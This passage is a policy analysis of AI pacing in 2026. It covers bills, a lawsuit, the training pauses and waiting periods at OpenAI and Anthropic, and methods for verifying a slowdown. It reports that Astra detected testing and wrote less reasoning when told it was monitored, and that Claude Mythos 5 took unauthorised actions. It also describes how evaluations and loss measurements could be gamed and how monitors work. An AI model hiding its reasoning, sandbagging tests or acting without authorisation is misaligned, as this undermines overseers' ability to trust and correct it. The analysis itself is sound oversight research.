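In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The bill would do what Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. One advantage is that the pause would not depend on a regulator to judge each new model. But the permanent ban would still require someone to decide when a system had surpassed human abilities, and models already surpass them in some fields but not in others.

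Amodei also supports three bills aimed at restraining China, which Zvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills would not directly slow American companies. Amodei argues that the United States can be more careful at home if it keeps advanced chips away from its main competitor.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

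### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

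Those warnings may help show that the companies know about the danger. It is much harder to persuade a judge to stop an entire line of research over harm that has mostly not happened yet. With no specialist agency to help, the court would also have to decide which models were too advanced and find a way to check that five companies had stopped training them.

Four of the five companies are also defendants in the *Buist* case, so they face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for refusing to stop. Both sets of plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' public statements. The *Buist* plaintiffs would have nothing to object to if a company slowed down on its own, but that company would be taking the commercial risk that led Anthropic to withdraw its original pause commitment.

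## Training delays and waiting periods at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took some of that risk by stopping part of its training for a few weeks without requiring its rivals to do the same. Neither company stopped developing AI altogether.

### The pauses of August and September

In early August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also delayed training. The main reasons it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.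 This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the one that requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to extend its monitoring, secure its research environments and have testers attack them. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until smaller runs had tested the new safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. The forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

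The new monitoring rules may matter more than the two weeks. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot rule out a breach within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. In July, the alarm came days after the attack on Hugging Face. Altman warned that the safeguards use a meaningful amount of computing power, so they will slow OpenAI slightly for as long as it keeps them.

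The pause did not settle whether Astra was safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause of fixed length ends on schedule whatever the tests find, unless the company has also decided which results would extend it.

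OpenAI did hold back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Shelving it was expensive because OpenAI had already paid to train it, but customers waited only until November for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also described a September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models.

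In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its August risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But about two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had disclosed in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

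Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during this period, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. The pause therefore depended partly on results, though Anthropic set the criteria and decided when teams had met them.

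### What Anthropic slowed from November

Amodei announced a second set of measures on 30 November. The most prominent was the delay to pretraining. He wanted better protection for the new model's weights and better alignment before training began, and said that no incident, or serious suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held some advanced models back from general release and restricted its own staff's use of one model while it kept testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

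| | What it stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | January 2027, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| Hold on releases | General release of new frontier models | Sales of models already released | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable | Safety research with the new model, and any research with older ones | 14 days after training |

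Amodei calls only the waiting period an experiment. He describes Anthropic's actions collectively as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time, so none of them is yet a standing rule like those in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 others were now joining them, including senior technical leaders. Judging by LinkedIn's July figures, 100 people are just under 2% of Anthropic's staff. The effect on research could be larger than that percentage suggests, because some of these people would otherwise have led work on the next model.

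Their work includes building highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many an attacker could have used. Better security is valuable even if it doesn't slow development, because a thief who copied the weights of a new Claude model could ignore every pause and waiting period Anthropic had adopted.

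Some of the work has to come before pretraining, because a poor choice of data or architecture would be hard to undo after months of training. Anthropic is improving its training data and assessing whether major new methods would make a model harder to monitor before it uses them. METR's evaluators cannot look at model architecture, so they may be unable to check the part of the assessment that covers it.

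### Why six weeks might delay danger by only a few days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but considers the delay much less important than the waiting period would be if Anthropic kept it.

The estimate comes from the group's forecasting model, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The group published an earlier version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The basic idea is a feedback loop:

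1. Researchers, helped by AI, run experiments and find better methods.
2. Better methods and more training compute produce more capable models.
3. The new models help more with research, which speeds up the first step.

Delaying a pretraining run interrupts the second step, but the estimate is based on the assumption that research and development continue. When the run starts, it can use any methods discovered during the delay, so the later model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models. It mainly loses the extra help its researchers would have had from the next model during the six weeks they have to work without it.

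A simple calculation shows how small this loss could be. Let *s* be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the new model arrives 42 days late, research falls behind by

42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

The company loses two days if the new model makes research 5% faster, and about three days if it makes research 8% faster. These results match the AI Futures Project's estimate, which comes from a far more complicated model. The loss grows with the speedup, reaching 14 days if research is 50% faster and 21 days if it is twice as fast.

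The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much each new model speeds up research. If four successive models contributed equally and caused all of the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, each would have made research about 19% faster. Delaying one of them by six weeks would then set research back by about a week, which is more than Lifland's estimate but far less than six weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from a later model. If the next Claude model were the first with a particular dangerous ability, delaying its training by six weeks could delay that ability by almost as long. Researchers might recover some time by finding better methods, but they would still need to train the model. The AI Futures Project's figure is a median over many possible futures, so it can be small even if the delay would matter a great deal in a few of them.

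Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". He argues that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. According to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he says in a footnote that smaller-scale work will recover some but not most of the lost time.

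Both views can be right, because Amodei is measuring Anthropic's position in a race and Lifland is measuring the time until AI becomes dangerous. Six weeks could decide which company has the best model in the spring of 2027 but barely change when some company automates AI research. Lifland's measure is more relevant to people who want to pace the frontier, because they mostly care about how soon AI becomes dangerous. Spending six weeks improving the alignment and security of Anthropic's next model could also make it safer, even if it arrives only slightly later.

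### The waiting period in numbers

The 14-day waiting period applies to every model that advances the frontier, so its effect can accumulate as the pretraining delay's cannot. How much it accumulates depends on how long the company takes to build each generation. If a generation takes *d* days and the wait adds *w* days during which no progress happens, then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (*d* + *w*).

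| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

A 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by only about 7% if each generation takes 180 days, but by almost a third if each takes 30 days. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as AI speeds up research, which makes it well suited to recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker.

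However, the table overstates the effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose a generation takes 30 days with the newest model, which does research twice as fast as its predecessor. In the 14 days of waiting, the older model does as much as the new one would have done in seven. The new model then needs 23 more days, so the generation takes 37 days instead of 44. The company completes 9.9 generations a year, compared with 8.3 if it had done nothing during the wait. If the new model were only 10% faster, the company would complete 11.7, so the rule would barely slow it down.

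If the wait were longer than the time needed to build a generation, as a 90-day wait might be, the company could finish the next generation using only the previous model, before using the new one for capabilities research. It would then have several new models that it could study but not use to build others. Researchers would have more time to find flaws, but also more models to examine.

Lifland's estimates account for continued research with older models. If Anthropic kept a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer estimate assumes that the wait starts in January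 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. All these figures are very uncertain.

Even so, a 14-day wait could do far more than the six-week delay, because it keeps the newest model out of the feedback loop every time. Lifland also thinks the experiment is useful practice. If Anthropic learns now which teams need exceptions and how staff try to get around the rule, a longer wait will be easier to introduce later.

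The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that humanity loses control of AI after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait before each generation would delay that by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during the waits. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He therefore objects that Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry but will not adopt one alone.

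Häggström's arithmetic is right, and his assumption that research stops during each wait favours Anthropic. His moral argument is harder to apply because a wait at Anthropic delays the danger only if no other company reaches the same point first. Suppose Anthropic would fully automate AI research one month before OpenAI. If Anthropic delayed itself by three months, the milestone would come only one month later, because OpenAI would reach it without a waiting period. A longer wait might still be worth it for that month, or for the pressure it put on OpenAI to follow, but most of the benefit would depend on how OpenAI responded.

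The rule also needs a clear starting point. A reader commenting on a nine-month version of the idea on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that it is hard to decide when training ends. A company may finish pretraining in March, continue reinforcement learning until June and then update the model every few weeks. A 14-day wait starting in March would end long before the model was at its most capable. If the wait restarted after every update, researchers might rarely be allowed to use the latest version. Anthropic counts from the end of training and applies the rule only to models that advance the frontier, but it has to interpret both conditions itself.

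### What slowing down costs

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. In the same section, as Tech Trenches points out, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic had therefore decided on a delay before METR published its estimate of the acceleration and before the company declared that its own policy threshold had been met.

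Amodei wrote in November that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A month earlier, he had written on X that withholding Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Neither statement includes a figure for the lost revenue.

Anthropic's rivals did not wait. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and says the model ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Rodriguez argues that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Coding tools are a good example because programmers can quickly switch to a better model. But a delay to pretraining in November mostly affects what Anthropic can sell in 2027, so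 it would have done the company little harm by the end of the year.

Anthropic also continued to release products. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share sale. Tech Trenches concludes that everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. Anthropic had therefore not yet had to choose between keeping to its slower pace and making its next sale, though the training delay may still have been real.

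The effect on China might be smaller than Amodei fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that American developers lead by six to seven months, so Anthropic would lose between a fifth and a quarter of that lead if it lost the full six weeks. But ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models and methods, and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. When an American company delays a model's public release, Chinese developers have to wait longer to learn from it, so their distance from the frontier may not change much.

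That reasoning applies better to Anthropic's hold on releases than to its pretraining delay. Chinese developers can keep learning from the models already on sale while Anthropic waits to train the next one, and OpenAI and Google are still releasing new models. According to ChinaTalk, restrictions on research inputs would shrink American companies' lead, though probably not eliminate it.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. The company sold its shares at $83 on 19 November. They fell to $73.85 by 25 November but were trading at $102.34 early in the afternoon of 30 November, up 11% that day. This rise may not mean that investors approved of the essay, or even that they did not care about losing six weeks.

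Other explanations for the 11% rise are at least as plausible. The shares had already gained almost 25% from their low before the essay came out, since an 11% rise implies a previous close of about $92. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of the day of the rise, which forced index funds to buy them. And anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month. One day's price is therefore weak evidence of what investors would do if a much longer delay caused Anthropic to fall behind.

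The listing could still make the next delay harder. Anthropic now has public shareholders who can sell whenever a rival releases a better model, and employees who can see how a delay affects the value of their shares. But the risk factors give the company some protection, because investors who bought shares after reading that safety work might slow Anthropic down would struggle to claim that it had misled them.

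### Whether outsiders can believe the dates

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider has seen the original schedule. If that is right, a company could plan to start a training run in January, announce that it had planned to start in November, and get credit for a delay that never happened. It might also postpone a run because its chips or data were not ready and give safety as the reason.

The prospectus makes the first of these less likely. A false statement to investors can have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus is also evidence about the motive, because Anthropic gave the same security reason to investors, who mainly wanted to know about its profits. In October, however, Anthropic mentioned only protecting its weights. Amodei added alignment as a second reason in his essay, after the company had gone public.

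The dates are too vague for outsiders to work out the length of the delay. If Anthropic had planned to start training on 20 November, a six-week delay would take it to 1 January. If it had planned to start on 1 November and now starts on 31 January, the delay is 13 weeks. Both fit "at least six weeks, from November to January". If training started in late January, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had originally planned that delay or had extended it because the safety work went badly.

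METR's team at Anthropic could help, and may have seen the schedule change, since its members arrived before the original start date. They would still need to know what Anthropic requires before it will start the run. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress, but "satisfied" could mean fixing every serious vulnerability or feeling more comfortable. In August, Anthropic gave its reassigned teams specific security criteria to meet. If it published similar criteria for the January run, evaluators could report whether it had met them.

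The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and some projects improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a new model might design a faster way to detect cheating during reinforcement learning. The tool would make training safer, but it would also keep the company from wasting computing power on models that have learned to cheat, which would make the next model more capable. Anthropic could honestly classify the project either way. METR's evaluators might be able to see which model worked on it, but to check compliance they would first need Anthropic to define what counts as safety research.

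## How a slowdown across companies could be verified

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed that frontier developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring models' chains of thought. The proposal does not specify who would judge compliance. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI adopted it, each company would have to convince the other two that its declared models were within the limit and that it was not training others in secret. Embedded evaluators could help a great deal with checking the declared models, but they would have much more trouble detecting secret ones, which a company could train on systems the evaluators never see.

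The companies could base the limit on any of four quantities.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How a company could falsify it | What an embedded evaluator could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The company, and its cloud provider if it rents chips | Leave some training out of the total | Whether the logs match the chips' running time and power use |
| Capability scores | The company, until release | Test a weaker version, or test the model badly | The score, by choosing the version and running the tests |
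| Pretraining loss | The company | Train the model to predict certain text badly | The loss on a secret test set, and whether the training code and data look normal |
| AI's share of research | The company | Credit people with work that AI did | Whether a sample of projects matches the company's figures |

### Why a limit on compute fails by itself

Training compute is the easiest of the four to count:

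operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds of training.

If a company ran 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second but ran at 40% of that speed, the chips would perform about 10^26 operations in total. An evaluator could compare this figure with the company's job logs, cloud bills and electricity use. The agreement would have to define which computation counts, since a company could use an existing model to write training data for a new one and leave that computation out of its total.

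The bigger problem is that companies keep learning to do more with the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, after less than five months, companies that froze their compute would get as much from it as they would have from twice the amount at the start (6^0.39 ≈ 2, with time in years). Over six weeks, the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, the gain would be equivalent to about 23% more compute (6^(42/365) ≈ 1.23).

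The rate is uncertain. If efficiency triples each year, the doubling takes about seven and a half months, and if it rises tenfold, less than four. The companies could lower the cap over time to compensate, but they would first have to agree on how fast their methods were improving, and few of them want their rivals to know that.

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap on training compute at that level would have missed them. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of these models' compute have typically been too high, so a rival could not rely on such estimates.

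Compute may still be worth limiting, because researchers need it to test new methods. A cap on all research computing, rather than only on the largest training run, would probably slow algorithmic progress too. But evaluators would then have to check the records of many small experiments.

### Capability scores

A capability score reflects better methods as well as more compute, which is one reason Amodei prefers capability thresholds in law. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which Anthropic based its own, treats models like students taking exams of different difficulty:

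expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers estimate all three values by fitting the equation to many results at once.

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. If the companies agreed to halve that rate, the scores would not be precise enough to reveal small violations. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, runs from 153.7 to 159.7, a six-point range equal to nearly five months of progress at 15 points a year.

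The companies would also need to use the same tests. Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be directly compared with the public scores, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group. An independent body could write shared tests and keep them secret, so that no company could train a model to fail them.

A company trying to stay under a limit would want a low score. It could give the model too little time, omit useful tools or submit an early checkpoint. An embedded evaluator could choose the checkpoint and try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by briefly training it on similar tasks. This would be less reliable with models that recognise tests and change their behaviour, as Astra sometimes did.

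In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work because they are biased towards tasks that are easy to check. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. If he is right, a limit on benchmark scores could stop companies from training models that are not much more useful, or more dangerous, than the last ones. The limit might still miss progress that matters. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

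### Pretraining loss

Pachocki would base the limit partly on pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Researchers measure how well a pretrained model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in text that it has not trained on:

loss = the average of −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI measures loss on a test set drawn from its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He likes the measure partly because loss has kept falling as models gained abilities that nobody had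 predicted, whereas a benchmark can reveal only abilities that someone has thought to test.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A limit at 0.70 could therefore be urgent or almost irrelevant, depending on which trend continues.

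The jump may not last. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits that account. A company catching up this way could improve quickly for a few months and then slow down without any agreement. Anyone judging a pacing pledge by the loss curve would have to avoid mistaking that slowdown for compliance.

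Other measures did not show the same break in 2026. METR suggested in a research note on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which single-token loss would not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, but he opposes relying on loss alone because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

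| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He also reports that Anthropic's larger recent models did better on an automated test of misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He admits that this evidence is hard to interpret because the models have also become more aware of being tested. He accepts that stronger pretrained models can do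 more reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's case for limiting them until monitoring improves.

### How a company could cheat on loss

A company could make a powerful model look weak when measured by perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

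A less obvious trick could be enough to make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a company trained a model with a loss of 0.76 to give the right answer a probability of only one in a million on 1% of tokens. Each of those tokens would have a loss of about 13.8, raising the average to roughly 0.89. The model would then look almost as weak as GPT-4 while predicting the other 99% of tokens as well as before.

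Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss falls quickly. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch blatant cheating. Changes with a plausible research purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would be harder to judge. The companies would need an adjudicator to decide these cases and update the rules.

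Even honestly reported losses could be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, one company's model could have a loss of 0.8 per token with tokens averaging four bytes, while another's has a loss of 1.0 per token with tokens averaging five bytes. Both have a loss of 0.2 per byte, so they predict text equally well. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, whom Zvi quotes, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. Microsoft itself has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

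Even if nobody cheated, companies could keep finding better training methods while they waited. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If efficiency rose sixfold during a one-year limit, a company that then broke the agreement could use all of that improvement in its next training run. Thieves could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because it would delay dangerous capabilities and give companies a standard to improve, but they would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

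### AI's share of research

The companies could instead limit the share of their research that AI does. This would directly address recursive self-improvement, but that share is the hardest of the four quantities to define. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development since August and had taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

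An embedded evaluator could check the first figure by examining 200 randomly chosen projects. If Claude led 26% of all projects, its share of the sample would usually fall between 20% and 32%, so a true share of 40% would be fairly easy to detect. The evaluator would still need a clear rule for who leads a project. If a researcher suggests an idea in one sentence and Claude does everything else, the company could reasonably credit either.

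Anthropic also published the share of its research computing that went to safety, which was 6% in one week in July. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes shifting resources as the main form of pacing. Once automated research passed a dangerous threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work on safety or on spreading the benefits of existing AI. Evaluators could check which projects used the computing but, as with Anthropic's 14-day rule, someone would first have to define safety research.

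Anthropic's monitoring data show how much material evaluators would have to check. The company examined more than 30,000 agents working at the same time and over a billion of their decisions. Its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 per billion. A few evaluators could read only a sample of those and would need software to search the rest.

Kaplan suggests combining capability benchmarks taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI accelerates research, embedded auditors and waiting periods. This combination is harder to cheat than a single limit. For example, a company that hid a model's strength from the loss test would also have to make the model do badly on benchmarks. But the measures can disagree, as they did in 2026, so the companies would need to decide in advance what happens in that case.

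### Checking without trust

None of these measures would reveal a training run in a data centre that evaluators did not know about. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposed a way to find one:

1. Authorities keep track of advanced AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect thousands of them.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
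3. Companies record how they trained each model, including the data, the code and intermediate checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, ask the company which training run produced each snapshot, and re-run parts of that run to see if the results match.

The inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a secret run uses a share *f* of the registered chips and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is

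1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Examining 60 chips gives a 95% chance of finding the run if it uses 5% of the chips, but only a 45% chance if it uses 1%. These odds apply only to chips in the registry, so inspectors would also have to watch for smuggling and for factories that under-report their output.

Location checks could help detect smuggled chips. A chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the reply cannot travel faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country its chips were in.

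In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested the re-running of training on small language models, about the size of GPT-2. A model temporarily performs especially well on data it has just been trained on, which helps inspectors tell whether a company used the data it listed. Their methods caught a wide range of cheating attempts, including all known attacks from earlier research of this kind.

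A frontier model would be much harder to check. Different chips produce slightly different numerical results, so inspectors would have to accept small mismatches, which a cheater might exploit. Inspectors would also need a secure place to re-run the training, since the code and data are among a company's most valuable secrets.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical tools were not ready, but that inspectors could often use greater access instead. For example, inspectors who cannot yet trust a chip's own record could visit the data centre, count the chips and look at how they are wired together. This would allow verification to start sooner, but companies and governments would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

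In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The inspecting side can help build the separate devices, so it does not have to trust the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues warned that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined attackers.

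A monitoring device could measure the power chips use and the traffic between them. Large-scale pretraining requires chips to exchange a lot of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in smaller groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which closely resembles ordinary use.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter approach that goes far beyond pacing. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones, and training would stop for perhaps ten years. Two of the researchers argue in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this is feasible because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but they would still have to account for all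 the training-capable chips already in data centres.

**Whistleblowers** could reveal what inspectors miss, since a secret cluster needs people to build it, power it and run experiments on it. They would need protection from dismissal and a private way to contact evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does not provide that privacy, because it requires Apollo to involve OpenAI in such contacts.

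By late 2026, companies could already have started verifying a slowdown with embedded evaluators, shared tests and inspections of known data centres. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements later. Faster work seems sensible even if one opposes slowing down now, since governments might otherwise want the option before the technology is ready.

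### What the United States and China have agreed

Even if American companies could verify one another's slowdown, they could still worry about China. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes the White House statement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council described the agreement in almost the same words.

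The agreement between Trump and Xi to set up an AI safety channel does not limit AI development. Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led by at least a year, and that it did not want to open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it could not verify a slowdown because each side decides what to report.

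Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers three days earlier, and that China opposed the restrictions.

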